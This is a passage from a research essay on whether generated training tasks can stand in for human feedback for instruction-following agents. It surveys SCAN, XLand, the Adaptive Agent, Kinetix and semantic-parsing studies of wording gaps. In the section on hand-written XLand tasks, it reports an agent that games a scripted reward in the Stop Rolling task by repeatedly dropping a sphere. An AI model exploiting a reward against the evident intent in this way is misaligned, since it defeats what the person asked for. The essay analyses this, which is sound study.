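Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) provide the best theoretical support for this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of artificial tasks in which each task combines up to K of M modules, so the number of tasks grows roughly as M^K. They trained ordinary feedforward networks on some combinations and tested them on others. As the number of tasks and the size of the networks grew, performance on the unseen combinations improved, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than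 the total number of tasks. With 16 modules combined three at a time, the networks explained 95% to 100% of the variance on held-out tasks, whether the researchers described each task with a code, a sentence or examples.

They also prove that a network can approximate every task in one broad family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. Memorising the tasks one by one would take exponentially many neurons, so as the family grows, the general solution becomes much simpler than memorisation. The experiments suggest that training tends to find the general solution. The findings also held in a grid world where the reward functions were combinations of parts, which is close to what a goal grammar produces.

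But this result holds only if every module appears somewhere in training and no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. If a module never appears, as would be the case for "gently" in XLand, the network can't learn it and generally fails on tasks that contain it.

### A word learned alone

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, had earlier shown that a network can fail badly at combining a part with others when that part appears only by itself in training. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands that a small grammar generates from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and tried 180 configurations in each experiment.

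The best networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. Training on just 4% of the commands was enough for about 93%. In another experiment, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, along with every command for the other verbs, including "walk twice" and "run around left". The best configuration scored 1.2% on commands such as "jump twice".

The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni suggest this is because the left-turn action also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen how it fits among other actions. A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can understand "jump twice" without seeing an example, but the networks improved only gradually as composed "jump" commands were added to the training data, reaching 38.3% accuracy with eight of them, 77.8%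 with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

Networks trained on commands that take up to 22 actions also did poorly on longer commands, getting at most 20.8% right on those that take 24 to 48 actions.

The 99.8% and the 1.2% come from the same grammar and the same kinds of network, so a near-perfect score on randomly held-out tasks is very weak evidence of performance on requests that differ systematically from the training tasks. These networks are old, and the benchmark is also open to doubt. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. A later study with another compositional dataset, *-CFQ* (2020), found such generalisation difficult at every training-set size with model size and the number of training steps fixed, although more data kept helping.

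### Richer experience

Agents that act in a simulated world have done better. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a 3D room to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift one of the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, the agent learned to lift every object and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time.

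Negation was harder. The agent learned to "find" every object, but it practised instructions to find something that is "not" a given object for only some of them. Each room held two objects, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. After practising "not" with 6 objects, the agent followed new "not" instructions 40% of the time, so it usually went to the object it should have avoided. With 40 objects it reached 60%, and with 100 it reached 78%. This is good evidence for the optimists, since the agent improved on untrained instructions purely because the training instructions were more varied. But three results are too few to show whether a thousand objects would bring the agent to 85% or 99%.

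Like adding instructions, changing how agents saw their environment improved their performance on new combinations. On a simplified putting task with ten objects, agents that viewed a flat grid from above scored 40% on new combinations, while agents in the 3D room scored 63%. Centring the grid view on the agent raised its score to 60% without adding any tasks, so a count of goals doesn't capture the useful variety in what an agent sees.

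Hill and colleagues caution that lifting in their room hardly depends on an object's shape, and that the agent is far from fully systematic. The agent had also practised with every noun in the tests. A generator given the verbs and nouns could have produced every test instruction, so the results are mainly evidence about s_in in the coverage formula. They make a rise in s_out more plausible but do not measure it.

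### Generating the languages as well

A generator can also vary the rules for combining words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. In each episode, the network gets up to 14 examples and then has to interpret new phrases. Memorising the meanings doesn't help because they change every time, so the network has to learn to work out a language from a few examples.

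On a language held out from training, the network's sampled answers were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 human participants. On the "jump" problem, a standard transformer had an error rate of 99.27%. A transformer trained with a version of the method, on episodes in which words exchanged meanings, had an error rate of 0.22%. Training on varied, generated episodes, with no human answers to imitate, had taught the network to use a new word systematically.

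The same networks got every item wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if some phrases in it are new. The method therefore helps networks handle unfamiliar phrases, but not unfamiliar kinds of language.

Human data had a separate role in this study, which was to help the network reproduce people's systematic mistakes. People often assumed, for instance, that each word stands for exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni mixed such answers into training at roughly the rates they had observed in people. They then compared networks by the log-likelihood of the participants' responses, where a value closer to zero means a better prediction. A network trained only on rule-following answers scored −496.9, and one trained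 with human-like answers mixed in scored −358.1.

The difference was larger when participants had to guess the meanings of made-up phrases without any examples. The rule-following network scored −1,218.3, while a network trained on other participants' guesses scored −693.1. So training on generated languages taught composition very well, but predicting how people resolve an ambiguous phrase required evidence from people. Requests that use "near" or "tidy" involve ambiguity at least as often as they involve composition.

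### Diversity or quantity

Recent studies find that the variety of training tasks matters more than their number. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise pairs of properties, such as colour and shape, and tested them on pairs absent from training. Adding new colours, shapes and pairings improved performance on these pairs, but adding more images of the same training pairs did not. They prove that if a network represents each pair as the sum of a colour part and a shape part, seeing every colour and every shape in two pairings is enough for perfect generalisation. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 pairs out of 100. In practice, the networks developed this representation only when the training data were very diverse, and large pretrained vision models had it only partially.

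*DIVE* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that use software tools. Its synthetic tasks varied in the number and grouping of tools they covered. Greater variety improved performance on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. Adding tasks without variety mainly improved familiar routines and, at larger scale, could widen the gap on most of the unfamiliar benchmarks. Reinforcement learning added more to the gains from imitation as diversity increased.

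This is close to the experiment needed to resolve the dispute, but it tests a shift to new tools rather than to new users. Supervised fine-tuning also starts from a model already pretrained on a large amount of human text.

### What the scaling claim must predict

If generated diversity can replace human feedback, performance on human requests should keep rising as generated diversity grows, with human data held fixed.

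To test this, researchers would train a series of agents, each on more varied tasks than the last, with the same amount of practice so that variety is not confused with quantity. Every agent would start from the same pretrained model, if any, and receive the same demonstrations and judgements. The designers could not change the generator's vocabulary or sampling rule after seeing which human requests the agents failed, because fixing those gaps would indirectly add human data. An automatic procedure could still expand the vocabulary. People who had never seen the generator would write the test requests and judge the results. Their verdicts would not count as training data because they would only be used to measure the agents.

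It would help to report success separately for requests that the original goal language can state and requests that it can't. With the invented numbers above, improvement on stateable requests alone can't raise total success above 44%, so a higher total would show that practice is carrying over to requests outside the language. If the sceptics are right, total success should level off, and the remaining failures should mostly involve parts of requests that the language lacks, such as "gently", and standards such as "near".

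Improvement could also be too slow to be useful. If each tenfold increase in diversity added two percentage points, going from 42.5% to 82.5% would take 10^20 times the original diversity, more than any training run could use. The experiment therefore needs a second series of agents that also receive a modest amount of human feedback, at the same total cost. If the first series improves as diversity increases, then generated diversity helps, but it can replace human feedback only if the first series catches up with the second.

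## Experiments inside generated worlds: XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind ran parts of this experiment in its two large XLand projects. Both trained agents on generated tasks with scripted rewards, and the second compared task pools of different sizes with the same amount of training. But the test tasks came from the generator or the researchers. Members of the public took part only as players and never asked an agent for anything.

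### How the 2021 agent learned

Stooke and colleagues trained an agent that receives a camera image, the force it exerts on any object it is holding, and its goal, encoded as predicates rather than a sentence. When a goal has several options, the agent's network estimates how much reward each would bring, and the agent can switch if another option's estimate becomes higher.

Most tasks drawn at random from XLand are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn anything from them. The training system therefore tested each proposed task before using it by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. For example, the thresholds can be set to reject any task on which the agent scores more than 450 of the possible 900 points in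 even one of its ten episodes.

This filter selects only for difficulty. It keeps a goal as long as the agent can learn from it and drops it once the agent can achieve it, regardless of how many people, if any, would want it. The filter therefore changes g(x), the generator's probabilities, without moving them towards p(x), the probabilities of real requests.

The team trained a population of agents at once, each with its own thresholds. From time to time the system compared two agents and replaced the worse one with a copy of the better one, slightly changing the copy's settings. The comparison couldn't use raw rewards, because 100 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another.

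Stooke and colleagues therefore divided an agent's reward in each game by the reward of the best mixture of agents they had so far. An agent scores 0.9 if it earns 90 points in a game where the best mixture earns 100, but only 0.5 if it earns 400 where the best mixture earns 800. They then took the agent's score at every percentile from 0 to 50 across games. A score of 0.8 at the 10th percentile means that the agent reaches at least 80% of the reference reward in nine games out of ten. One agent counted as better than another only if it had at least as high a score at every one of these percentiles and a higher score at one or more. Because percentiles above 50 were ignored, excelling at a minority of games could not make up for failing at the rest.

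The process ran for five generations. At first, new agents learned partly by imitating the choices of the previous generation's best agent while they practised. This technique, called distillation, resembles behavioural cloning with a network in place of the human demonstrator. The earlier agent also joined the pool of opponents and partners.

In the first two generations, the agent earned reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This encouraged exploration. Without this alternation, an agent that can't see its reward has a reason to leave objects alone, since moving one might undo a goal it has already met.

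### Held-out tasks and ablations

The test set had 11,746 tasks, one for each combination of 1,678 world-game pairs and seven possible co-players. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of tasks, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of tasks and scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against the performance of a fixed group of earlier agents.

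Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which the agent earned no reward and concluded that no human could have solved them either. Most required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and a physics bug had put one object out of reach. The agent earned some reward on every other test task.

The team removed parts of the training process to find out which ones mattered. Early in training, the full method reached 84% participation (the share of tasks with any reward) after 16 billion steps. Without task selection or the do-and-undo reward, the agent learned nothing useful. In a later generation, removing task selection alone reduced the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Removing the population method lowered it by about 20%, and simplifying the network as well lowered it by about another 30%. The fifth generation overtook a fourth generation that had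 continued training for just as long.

A huge task space was therefore of little use without a good way to choose tasks from it. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the 10^37 that the grammar allows. None of these ablations changed the size of the task space, so they can't show whether 10^37 possible games were any better than a few million.

### Games designed by hand

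The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. The final agent averaged 585 points per task. No task can yield more than 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible result.

Some of these games resembled ones the agent had trained on. Training excluded hide and seek, but included games in which the agent had to see the other player while that player pursued a goal other than hiding. The agent had therefore practised the seeker's role, and only the combination with a hiding opponent was new. Its success is good evidence that it can recombine familiar goals against unfamiliar opponents.

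One of the hand-written tasks, Stop Rolling, shows how a scripted reward can differ from a person's judgement. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward whenever the sphere is off the red floor at the bottom and the agent isn't holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked the sphere up and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. Someone who had asked the agent to stop the ball rolling away would hardly have been satisfied. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere back up the slope and often trapped it between its body and a wall, which is much closer to what that request suggests. Further training on scripted tasks brought the behaviour closer to the obvious intention because trapping the sphere also earned more reward, and the scripted reward would not have led to this improvement if dropping the sphere had earned more.

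In another task, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which means lining them up with the purple cube in the middle. It shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds, reached the right arrangement by chance and stopped. Since it receives no reward signal while playing, it had to recognise success from the camera image. Its network seems to represent whether it has succeeded, because Stooke and colleagues could use the network's internal activity to distinguish rewarding from unrewarding situations with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%.

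The agent also coped well when the researchers changed its goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, it did almost as well as if it had started afresh with the new goal. This ability would be useful for responding to a person's correction, such as "No, the other one", provided that something had already turned the correction into a predicate.

The most striking case of tool use took place in a world with no ramp to the upper floor, a kind of world XLand's generator never produces. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it there with its gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been just a habit of moving things around when stuck. The agent's failures make that explanation more plausible. It got no reward on tasks that needed several ramps, and when its target lay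 across a chasm, it fell in and could not get out; the training worlds never contained a pit without an exit.

The agent also failed to lead another player to a particular floor. That player was programmed to follow the agent, but the agent didn't notice this, which would have required experimenting with the other player's behaviour.

### What 100 million more steps can do

Stooke and colleagues then trained the finished agent further on individual tasks from the hand-written set, for 100 million steps each. It averaged 39% of the maximum 900 points before this training and 77% after. New agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9% and mostly earned nothing. The finished agent even learned to lead the player following it to the target floor. This is strong evidence that practice on generated tasks makes it much easier to learn a task chosen for other reasons.

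The extra training took about 30 minutes because the simulator runs fast. At XLand's normal speed of 900 steps in two minutes, the 100 million steps would take 154 days and fill about 111,000 episodes. A script can compute the rewards for all of them with very little compute, but a person giving one verdict per episode would have to judge 111,000 episodes for a single task. This kind of fine-tuning would therefore be impractical for requests that only a person can judge.

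### The Adaptive Agent

A later DeepMind team tried to replace this extra training with learning during play. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) built the Adaptive Agent and trained it in a new version of XLand with production rules. Each rule has a condition and a result. For example, if the condition is near(yellow sphere, black cube), bringing these objects together makes both disappear, and a purple cube may appear in their place. The game can hide some or all of its rules from the player. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the objects needed to make it, so the player has to experiment.

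The agent gets a series of trials at each task, with one to six trials per task during training. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. An agent that remembers what went wrong in one trial can earn more reward in the next, so reinforcement learning gradually produced a network that learns while attempting a task. At test time its weights stay fixed, and it learns only through its memory.

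The new version can generate at least 10^40 tasks, but its goals are simpler than before. Each goal is a single relation between two things, with an optional "not". One player and twelve kinds of object make 13 things to relate, so four relations allow at most 2 × 4 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 goals, and many of those make no sense. Nearly all the variety comes from the worlds and the rules, so the number of tasks gives very little idea of how many different things one could ask the agent to do.

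Production rules overcome one limit of the older grammar, which could not express ordered goals such as "take the sphere there, then here". A rule can turn a yellow sphere purple when it reaches the first place, and the goal can be to have a purple sphere at the second. The sphere's colour then records the first visit. This depends on the designers' control over how objects behave, since a real ball would not change colour when it reached a place.

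For training, Bauer and colleagues combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion tasks. Their best selection method kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent predicted its own reward least accurately, and trained the agent on those. This method and a filter similar to the 2021 one both worked far better than choosing tasks at random. The type of memory also mattered, since a standard recurrent network failed to adapt while networks that could look back over their past observations succeeded.

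Extra trials improved the agent's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, with the largest gain between one trial and two. An agent with a longer memory that had trained on up to 24 trials per task kept improving for over 30 minutes.

### Larger networks and larger task pools

When Bauer and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, performance rose steadily as the part of the network that handles memory grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters. It rose most on harder tasks and when the agent had more trials. With the same computing budget for every network instead, one with 57 million parameters did best, though the researchers suspect that their software ran the larger networks inefficiently. The largest networks also needed a smaller network to imitate at the start of training. Without this, the 265-million-parameter version did worse than a version with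 23 million.

The more relevant comparison is between a pool of 200 million tasks and the full pool of 25 billion. At each of two network sizes, one agent trained on the small pool and another on the large pool, both for 25 billion steps and with the same teacher. Training on the large pool led to higher scores on held-out tasks, and the larger network benefited more from it. A trial takes at least 75 steps, so each agent completed at most about 333 million trials, enough to cover no more than 1.3% of the large pool. The large pool's advantage came from more varied tasks, since both agents had the same number of training steps.

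This result directly supports the optimists' claim that more variety, with the same amount of practice, improves performance on new tasks. But comparing two pool sizes can't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as the pool grows. The held-out tasks also came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment measured success on tasks the generator produces, not on what people ask for.

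Another experiment suggests that the number of tasks matters less than what they contain. Bauer and colleagues trained one series of agents in thousands of different landscapes, and another in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, performance fell as networks grew beyond 42 million parameters, whereas in the varied landscapes it was still improving at 75 million. The two series had different teachers and were evaluated on different tests, so the result is only suggestive, but it agrees with the findings on image classifiers and tool-using agents that repetitive data soon stops helping.

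### The human players

"Human-timescale" in the paper's title refers to a comparison with 100 people. They worked through 23 practice tasks and then attempted 30 that the researchers had designed by hand, reading the goal and any visible rules on a screen. Because players would remember a task they had already tried, each player attempted each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. About 19 people attempted each combination of task and number of trials.

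Both the agent and the people improved with more trials, and the agent's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The agent beat people at a task that required very precise handling of eight objects on a high plateau. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but the agent could not. This task required using a third object to push two others together without lifting or touching them. XLand's grammar can express such a task, but Bauer and colleagues note that the generator produces situations like it extremely rarely.

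Training excluded the 30 hand-designed tasks, but the researchers compared scores on them to choose the settings for their best agent. This probably raised the agent's scores on those tasks a little, but it can't explain why the agent improved from one trial to the next on the 1,000 generated tasks.

### Other generators and tasks designed by people

XLand needs a lot of computing power. Training the Adaptive Agent took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the idea as a much simpler grid world, with millions of ready-made tasks and training speeds of millions of steps per second. In a preliminary analysis, Nikulin and colleagues found these tasks challenging for their baseline agents.

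*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on transfer to human designs. The researchers generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles out of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. In every puzzle, the goal is to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. They then tested the agent on 74 puzzles they had designed by hand, some based on older tests such as landing a spacecraft or making a simulated animal run.

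Matthews and colleagues chose training puzzles by repeatedly testing the agent on random ones and keeping those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The value is highest for puzzles the agent solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves, so this method excludes the many impossible puzzles that the generator produces. They also tried a method from the same family as the Adaptive Agent's archive, but it did no better than random choice. The best way to choose tasks may therefore differ between generators.

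After 5 billion steps, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed puzzles at the first attempt and some of the medium ones. On the large ones it improved slowly and unevenly. The random generator could have produced all 74 puzzles, so limits in the task space don't explain the agent's failures on the large ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest that large random puzzles are more often impossible, so fewer of them provide useful practice. When they trained the general agent further on hard puzzles, it learned much faster than a new agent and solved some on which a new agent made no progress. This repeats the XLand result in a quite different kind of world.

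Kinetix can't test how well an agent follows instructions, because its goal never changes. A designer who wants the agent to walk has to build a body and place the blue shape where the agent can reach it only by walking. The agent's success rate doesn't measure how hard it was for the designer to turn that aim into a puzzle.

### What the held-out tests sample

The main tests differ in how far they depart from training, but they all measure success with a scripted check.

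| Test | Number of tasks | Who or what produced them | What was new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand 2021, test set | 11,746 | The generator, balanced across types of game | The particular games and worlds |
| XLand 2021, hand-written | 42 | The researchers | The particular tasks, and sometimes the kind of world |
| Adaptive Agent, test set | 1,000 | The training generator | The combinations of goal and rules, and the landscapes |
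| Adaptive Agent, hand-written | 30 for one player, 28 for two | The researchers | The particular tasks |
| Kinetix, hand-designed | 74 | The researchers | The particular puzzles |

Stooke and colleagues built the 2021 test set with equal numbers of games at different levels of competitiveness and balance, rather than sampling XLand at random, so that unusual kinds of game would be well represented. This is a sensible way to find an agent's weaknesses, but a figure such as 95% participation depends on those proportions.

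The hand-written tasks are the closest these studies come to human requests, since a person thought each one worth trying. But experts who knew the simulator wrote them, expressing the goals in its own predicates, mostly to test particular abilities.

### Whether fast adaptation makes coverage unnecessary

The Adaptive Agent suggests a different argument for generated tasks. No task space can contain every request, but it may not need to if generated practice teaches an agent to learn any new task within a few minutes. A person could then ask for something unfamiliar, and the agent would work it out. In the coverage formula, adaptation would raise s_out, the success rate on requests outside the goal language. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point when they write that useful agents should adapt to people after only a few interactions.

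The argument depends on what the agent adapts to. The 2021 agent receives no reward signal while playing, but the published list of the Adaptive Agent's inputs includes the reward from the previous step, which it receives at every step in both training and test trials. It may not always need this reward, since it also receives the goal and might learn to recognise success by sight. However, it learned to adapt while receiving a reward at every step based on a scripted check of whether the goal was met.

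If a person asks for the yellow sphere, a script can supply the reward signal, because the request fits the grammar. "Tidy up" could mean many different arrangements, so the signal has to come from somewhere else. The person could hold down a button whenever she likes what she sees, or a reward model or a pretrained language model could stand in for her. Each of these would be human feedback or rest on human data.

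Human effort could still fall substantially. Eight trials of 40 seconds take less than six minutes, whereas fine-tuning the 2021 agent on one task took 154 days of play. It is reasonable to ask someone who will want the same service every day to press a button for six minutes. This supports the intermediate view, in which a little human data directs a lot of generated practice, much better than it supports the claim that human data is unnecessary.

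Even the smaller claim goes beyond the experiments, because the Adaptive Agent is always given its goal. The game hides only the production rules, so the agent learns to discover how the world works. A person's request usually presents the opposite problem. If someone asks for a cup to be put on a table, the physics is familiar, but the agent has to find out where she wants the cup and how much care she expects. The Adaptive Agent's training never required it to work out an unknown goal from its reward.

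A generator could train that ability by hiding the goal and showing only the reward. A large goal language would then be a disadvantage, because a yes-or-no verdict after each attempt conveys at most one bit. Identifying one of 1,352 equally likely goals would take at least ten verdicts on average, and identifying one of 10^18 would take about 60. Reward at every step or the wording of the request could speed this up. Knowing which goals people usually have would also help, but that knowledge has to come from people.

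Bauer and colleagues also tried guiding the agent with demonstrations on six tasks. A skilled human player controlled the agent for the first trial, and the agent then continued alone. On two of the tasks, it then performed almost perfectly. In one of these, it had tended to head for a black cube even though its goal was a yellow one, and the demonstration corrected this. But on tasks the agent couldn't do before, such as Spacer Tool, the demonstration didn't help. The researchers suggest that these tasks were too different from anything in training. Human guidance could help the agent choose among skills it already had, but it would have needed different training to learn the missing ones.

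Adaptation also takes repeated attempts, and XLand resets the world after each one. If the agent knocks an object off a plateau in the first trial, the object is back in place for the second, whereas a cup broken in a real kitchen stays broken. Many requests also come up only once or must be done properly the first time, so the agent's score on its first trial matters far more for them than its score on its eighth.

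## Experiments on wording: training on template instructions, testing on human ones

The XLand agents received their goals as predicates, so their scores don't show how well they would handle a typed sentence. An agent can fail a typed request because it never trained on the goal (a goal gap) or because it trained on the goal but not on those words (a wording gap). For an agent that has put thousands of mugs on trays, "pop my cup on the tray" presents a wording gap, while "wash my cup" presents a goal gap.

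Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, separate the two with a simple factorisation. If z is a goal and w a wording, then

p(z, w) = p(z)·p(w | z),

where p(z) is how often people want z and p(w | z) is how often they then express it as w. A generator has its own version of each factor, and either can differ from people's.

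The wording gap looks easier to close without asking people anything new, because existing text already shows which words can replace which. A pretrained text encoder is a network that has learned from a large amount of human writing to turn sentences into lists of numbers, usually with similar meanings close together. The experiments below mostly use BERT, an encoder from Google. An agent with BERT therefore depends on human data, but not on feedback about its own tasks.

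### Typed commands in a simulated room

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents on template commands with scripted rewards and tested them on instructions typed by people. In the finding task, a 3D room contains two objects and the command names one of them, as in "Find a pillow". The agent gets a reward of 1 if it lifts the right object more than a metre off the ground and keeps it there for five time steps. In the putting task, the room contains three movable objects plus a bed and a tray, and a typical command is "Put a mug on the tray".

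To collect human wording for the putting task, the researchers showed people a red object and a white bed or tray, and asked them to tell somebody, without mentioning the colours, to place the red object on the white one. The goal was fixed and people chose their own wording, so this procedure isolates the wording gap well. People's instructions used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates, and included "place mug in the basket" and "Keep the cup in atub".

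The table gives success rates on the putting task. Placing a random object in a random place would succeed 17% of the time.

| Agent | Template | New word for the object | New words for object and place | Human instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99% | 48% | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces, no pretraining | 98% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| Word pieces and typing noise, no pretraining | 97% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
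| BERT, averaged over words | 99% | 94% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer | 99% | 93% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT with the extra layer and typing noise | 98% | 88% | 70% | 70% |
| People | – | – | – | 69% |

Without pretraining, the whole-word agent's success fell from 99% on templates to 36% on human instructions. BERT almost solved the problem of a single synonym, such as "cup" for "mug". But on full human instructions, the BERT agents trained without typing noise scored only 43% to 54%. An agent with no pretraining scored higher, at 56%, because it had trained on commands in which a program replaced each character, with a probability of 1 in 100, with its neighbour on the keyboard. Adding this noise to the training of the agent with BERT and an extra layer, which relates the words to what the agent sees, raised its score from 43% to 70%.

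Generated variety therefore closed part of the wording gap, as the optimists would hope. The researchers had to know that people mistype, but they didn't have to collect any typing errors for training.

In the finding task, the whole-word agent scored 91% on templates and 61% on human descriptions, where guessing would score 50%. An agent with BERT scored 93% on templates and 76% on human descriptions.

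Five people who were new to the game scored 75% on finding and 69% on putting, about the same as the best agents. Hill and colleagues infer that those agents must be close to perfect on instructions that give them a reasonable chance. Some instructions certainly didn't, since the writer of one had apparently mistaken a toy train for a tractor. But an average from five people playing twenty episodes each could easily be off by several points. An agent could also reach the same average as people by failing on some clear instructions that they follow and making lucky guesses on unclear ones.

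The test is also narrow. Every command in the putting task has the same verb, so an agent only needs to work out which of three objects and which of two places the speaker means. If somebody asked it to take the mug off the tray, it would probably try to put it on the tray instead. A script, rather than the person who typed the instruction, judged every attempt.

### Questions for a database

A semantic parser turns a sentence into a formal query that a database can run. The query plays the same role as a goal formula in XLand. Semantic parsing researchers have measured goal gaps and wording gaps on the same data.

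Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, start with a list of the database's properties and a phrase for each one. A general grammar combines these into queries, each with a clumsy sentence such as "article that has the largest publication date". Crowd workers then rewrite the sentences in natural English ("what is the newest published article?"), and the parser learns from the pairs. It answered 58.8% of held-out paraphrases correctly, averaged over eight subjects. On a standard set of questions about US geography, written independently of the grammar, a parser built this way scored 56.4%, when the best parsers scored about 90%.

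Herzig and Berant tried to explain such losses by training the same kind of parser on different data, using the geography questions and a set of questions about academic papers. To isolate the effect of wording, they took the queries behind the real questions, wrote each one in the grammar's clumsy English, and had 12 graduate students rephrase it.

| Training data | Accuracy, geography | Accuracy, papers |
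|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Students' paraphrases of the same queries | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Crowd workers' paraphrases of generated queries | 61.9% | 40.8% |

Wording alone caused a loss of about 9 percentage points, even though the students had instructions to depart significantly from the original sentence. Paraphrases tend to keep the structure of their source. Given "river that traverses california and that has the largest length", a worker wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", whereas a real question was "What is the longest river in California?" With an older type of word representation, the loss rose to about 13 points on geography and 11 on papers, so better pretraining reduces the loss.

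Replacing the real queries with generated ones lowered accuracy by a further 16 points on geography and 33 on papers. Some of that drop may be due to the crowd workers' weaker paraphrasing, but most of it is probably due to the goals. Negation appeared in 55% of the generated geography queries and 1% of the real ones. When the generator had produced a real question's structure, the parser got 78.7% right on geography and 65.6% on papers. For structures that never appeared in training, accuracy was 10.7% and 5.2%. Those questions were often more complex too, so novelty doesn't explain the whole difference, but the difference is much larger than any effect of wording.

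Generating more queries did cover more of the structures people use. For the questions about papers, 2,283 generated queries covered the structures of 64% of real questions, 91,739 covered 91%, and 655,516 covered 95%. These percentages exclude the few questions that the grammar can't express, however many queries it generates. The last increase multiplied the number of queries by about seven and raised coverage by four points, and every query in this method needs a human paraphrase.

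So Herzig and Berant reversed the procedure. They collected real questions without answers, used a program to find the five most similar generated sentences for each, and asked workers to pick the one with the same meaning. This cost $155 instead of $515 and raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 70.6%. Training on a modest number of real questions worked better than training on a larger number of paraphrased generated sentences, which supports the intermediate view.

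### Replacing the human paraphrasers

Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, leave the trained parser alone and translate the person's sentence into one that the parser already handles. They call this projection. If S is the set of synthetic sentences, the method picks

π(w) = the sentence s in S that minimises δ(embed(w), embed(s)),

where embed gives BERT's numerical representation of a sentence and δ is the distance between two of them. A parser trained only on synthetic sentences then interprets π(w).

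On Wang and colleagues' datasets, an ordinary parser trained on synthetic sentences produced exactly the right query for 19% of human questions. Building BERT into the parser raised this to 35%, and projection raised it to 37%. A parser with BERT that was trained on human questions reached 42%, so most of the gap between 19% and 42% closed without human paraphrases in training.

The team also tried BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows commands such as "put a yellow box next to a gray door". An agent trained on a million synthetic demonstrations succeeded on 56% of human instructions, or 54% with BERT built in. Projection reached 63%, compared with 59% for the original agent after further training on 2,048 human examples. But one person described the grey door as "the top door", and comparing sentences can't reveal which door that is without also looking at the room.

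*On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser* (Yin, Wieting and colleagues, 2021) made the process fully automatic by using a language model to paraphrase the generated sentences. The resulting parser came close to one trained on real questions, scoring 75.5% against 79.7% on the questions about papers and 74.1% against 81.9% on geography. This is the best result for generated data in this group of studies.

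It depends heavily on two less visible sources of human knowledge. The researchers added rules for the way people talk, such as "most recent" instead of "that has the largest publication year", and the rules for superlatives alone raised accuracy by about ten points in one comparison. They also used another language model, GPT-2, to estimate how natural each generated sentence was, and kept only the most natural 0.2% to 1%. This filter changes the goals as well as the wording, because it tends to remove goals that people rarely write about, such as finding the sum of the publication years of all papers on parsing. A pretrained model can therefore push a generator's goals towards p(z), at least for goals that the generator's grammar can already state. But how common a sentence is in written text is only a rough guide to how often people would ask for it.

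### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a pretrained model of images and text and learn from demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Results from them can show whether an encoder much stronger than BERT removes the wording gap, although they are not scripted-task agents.

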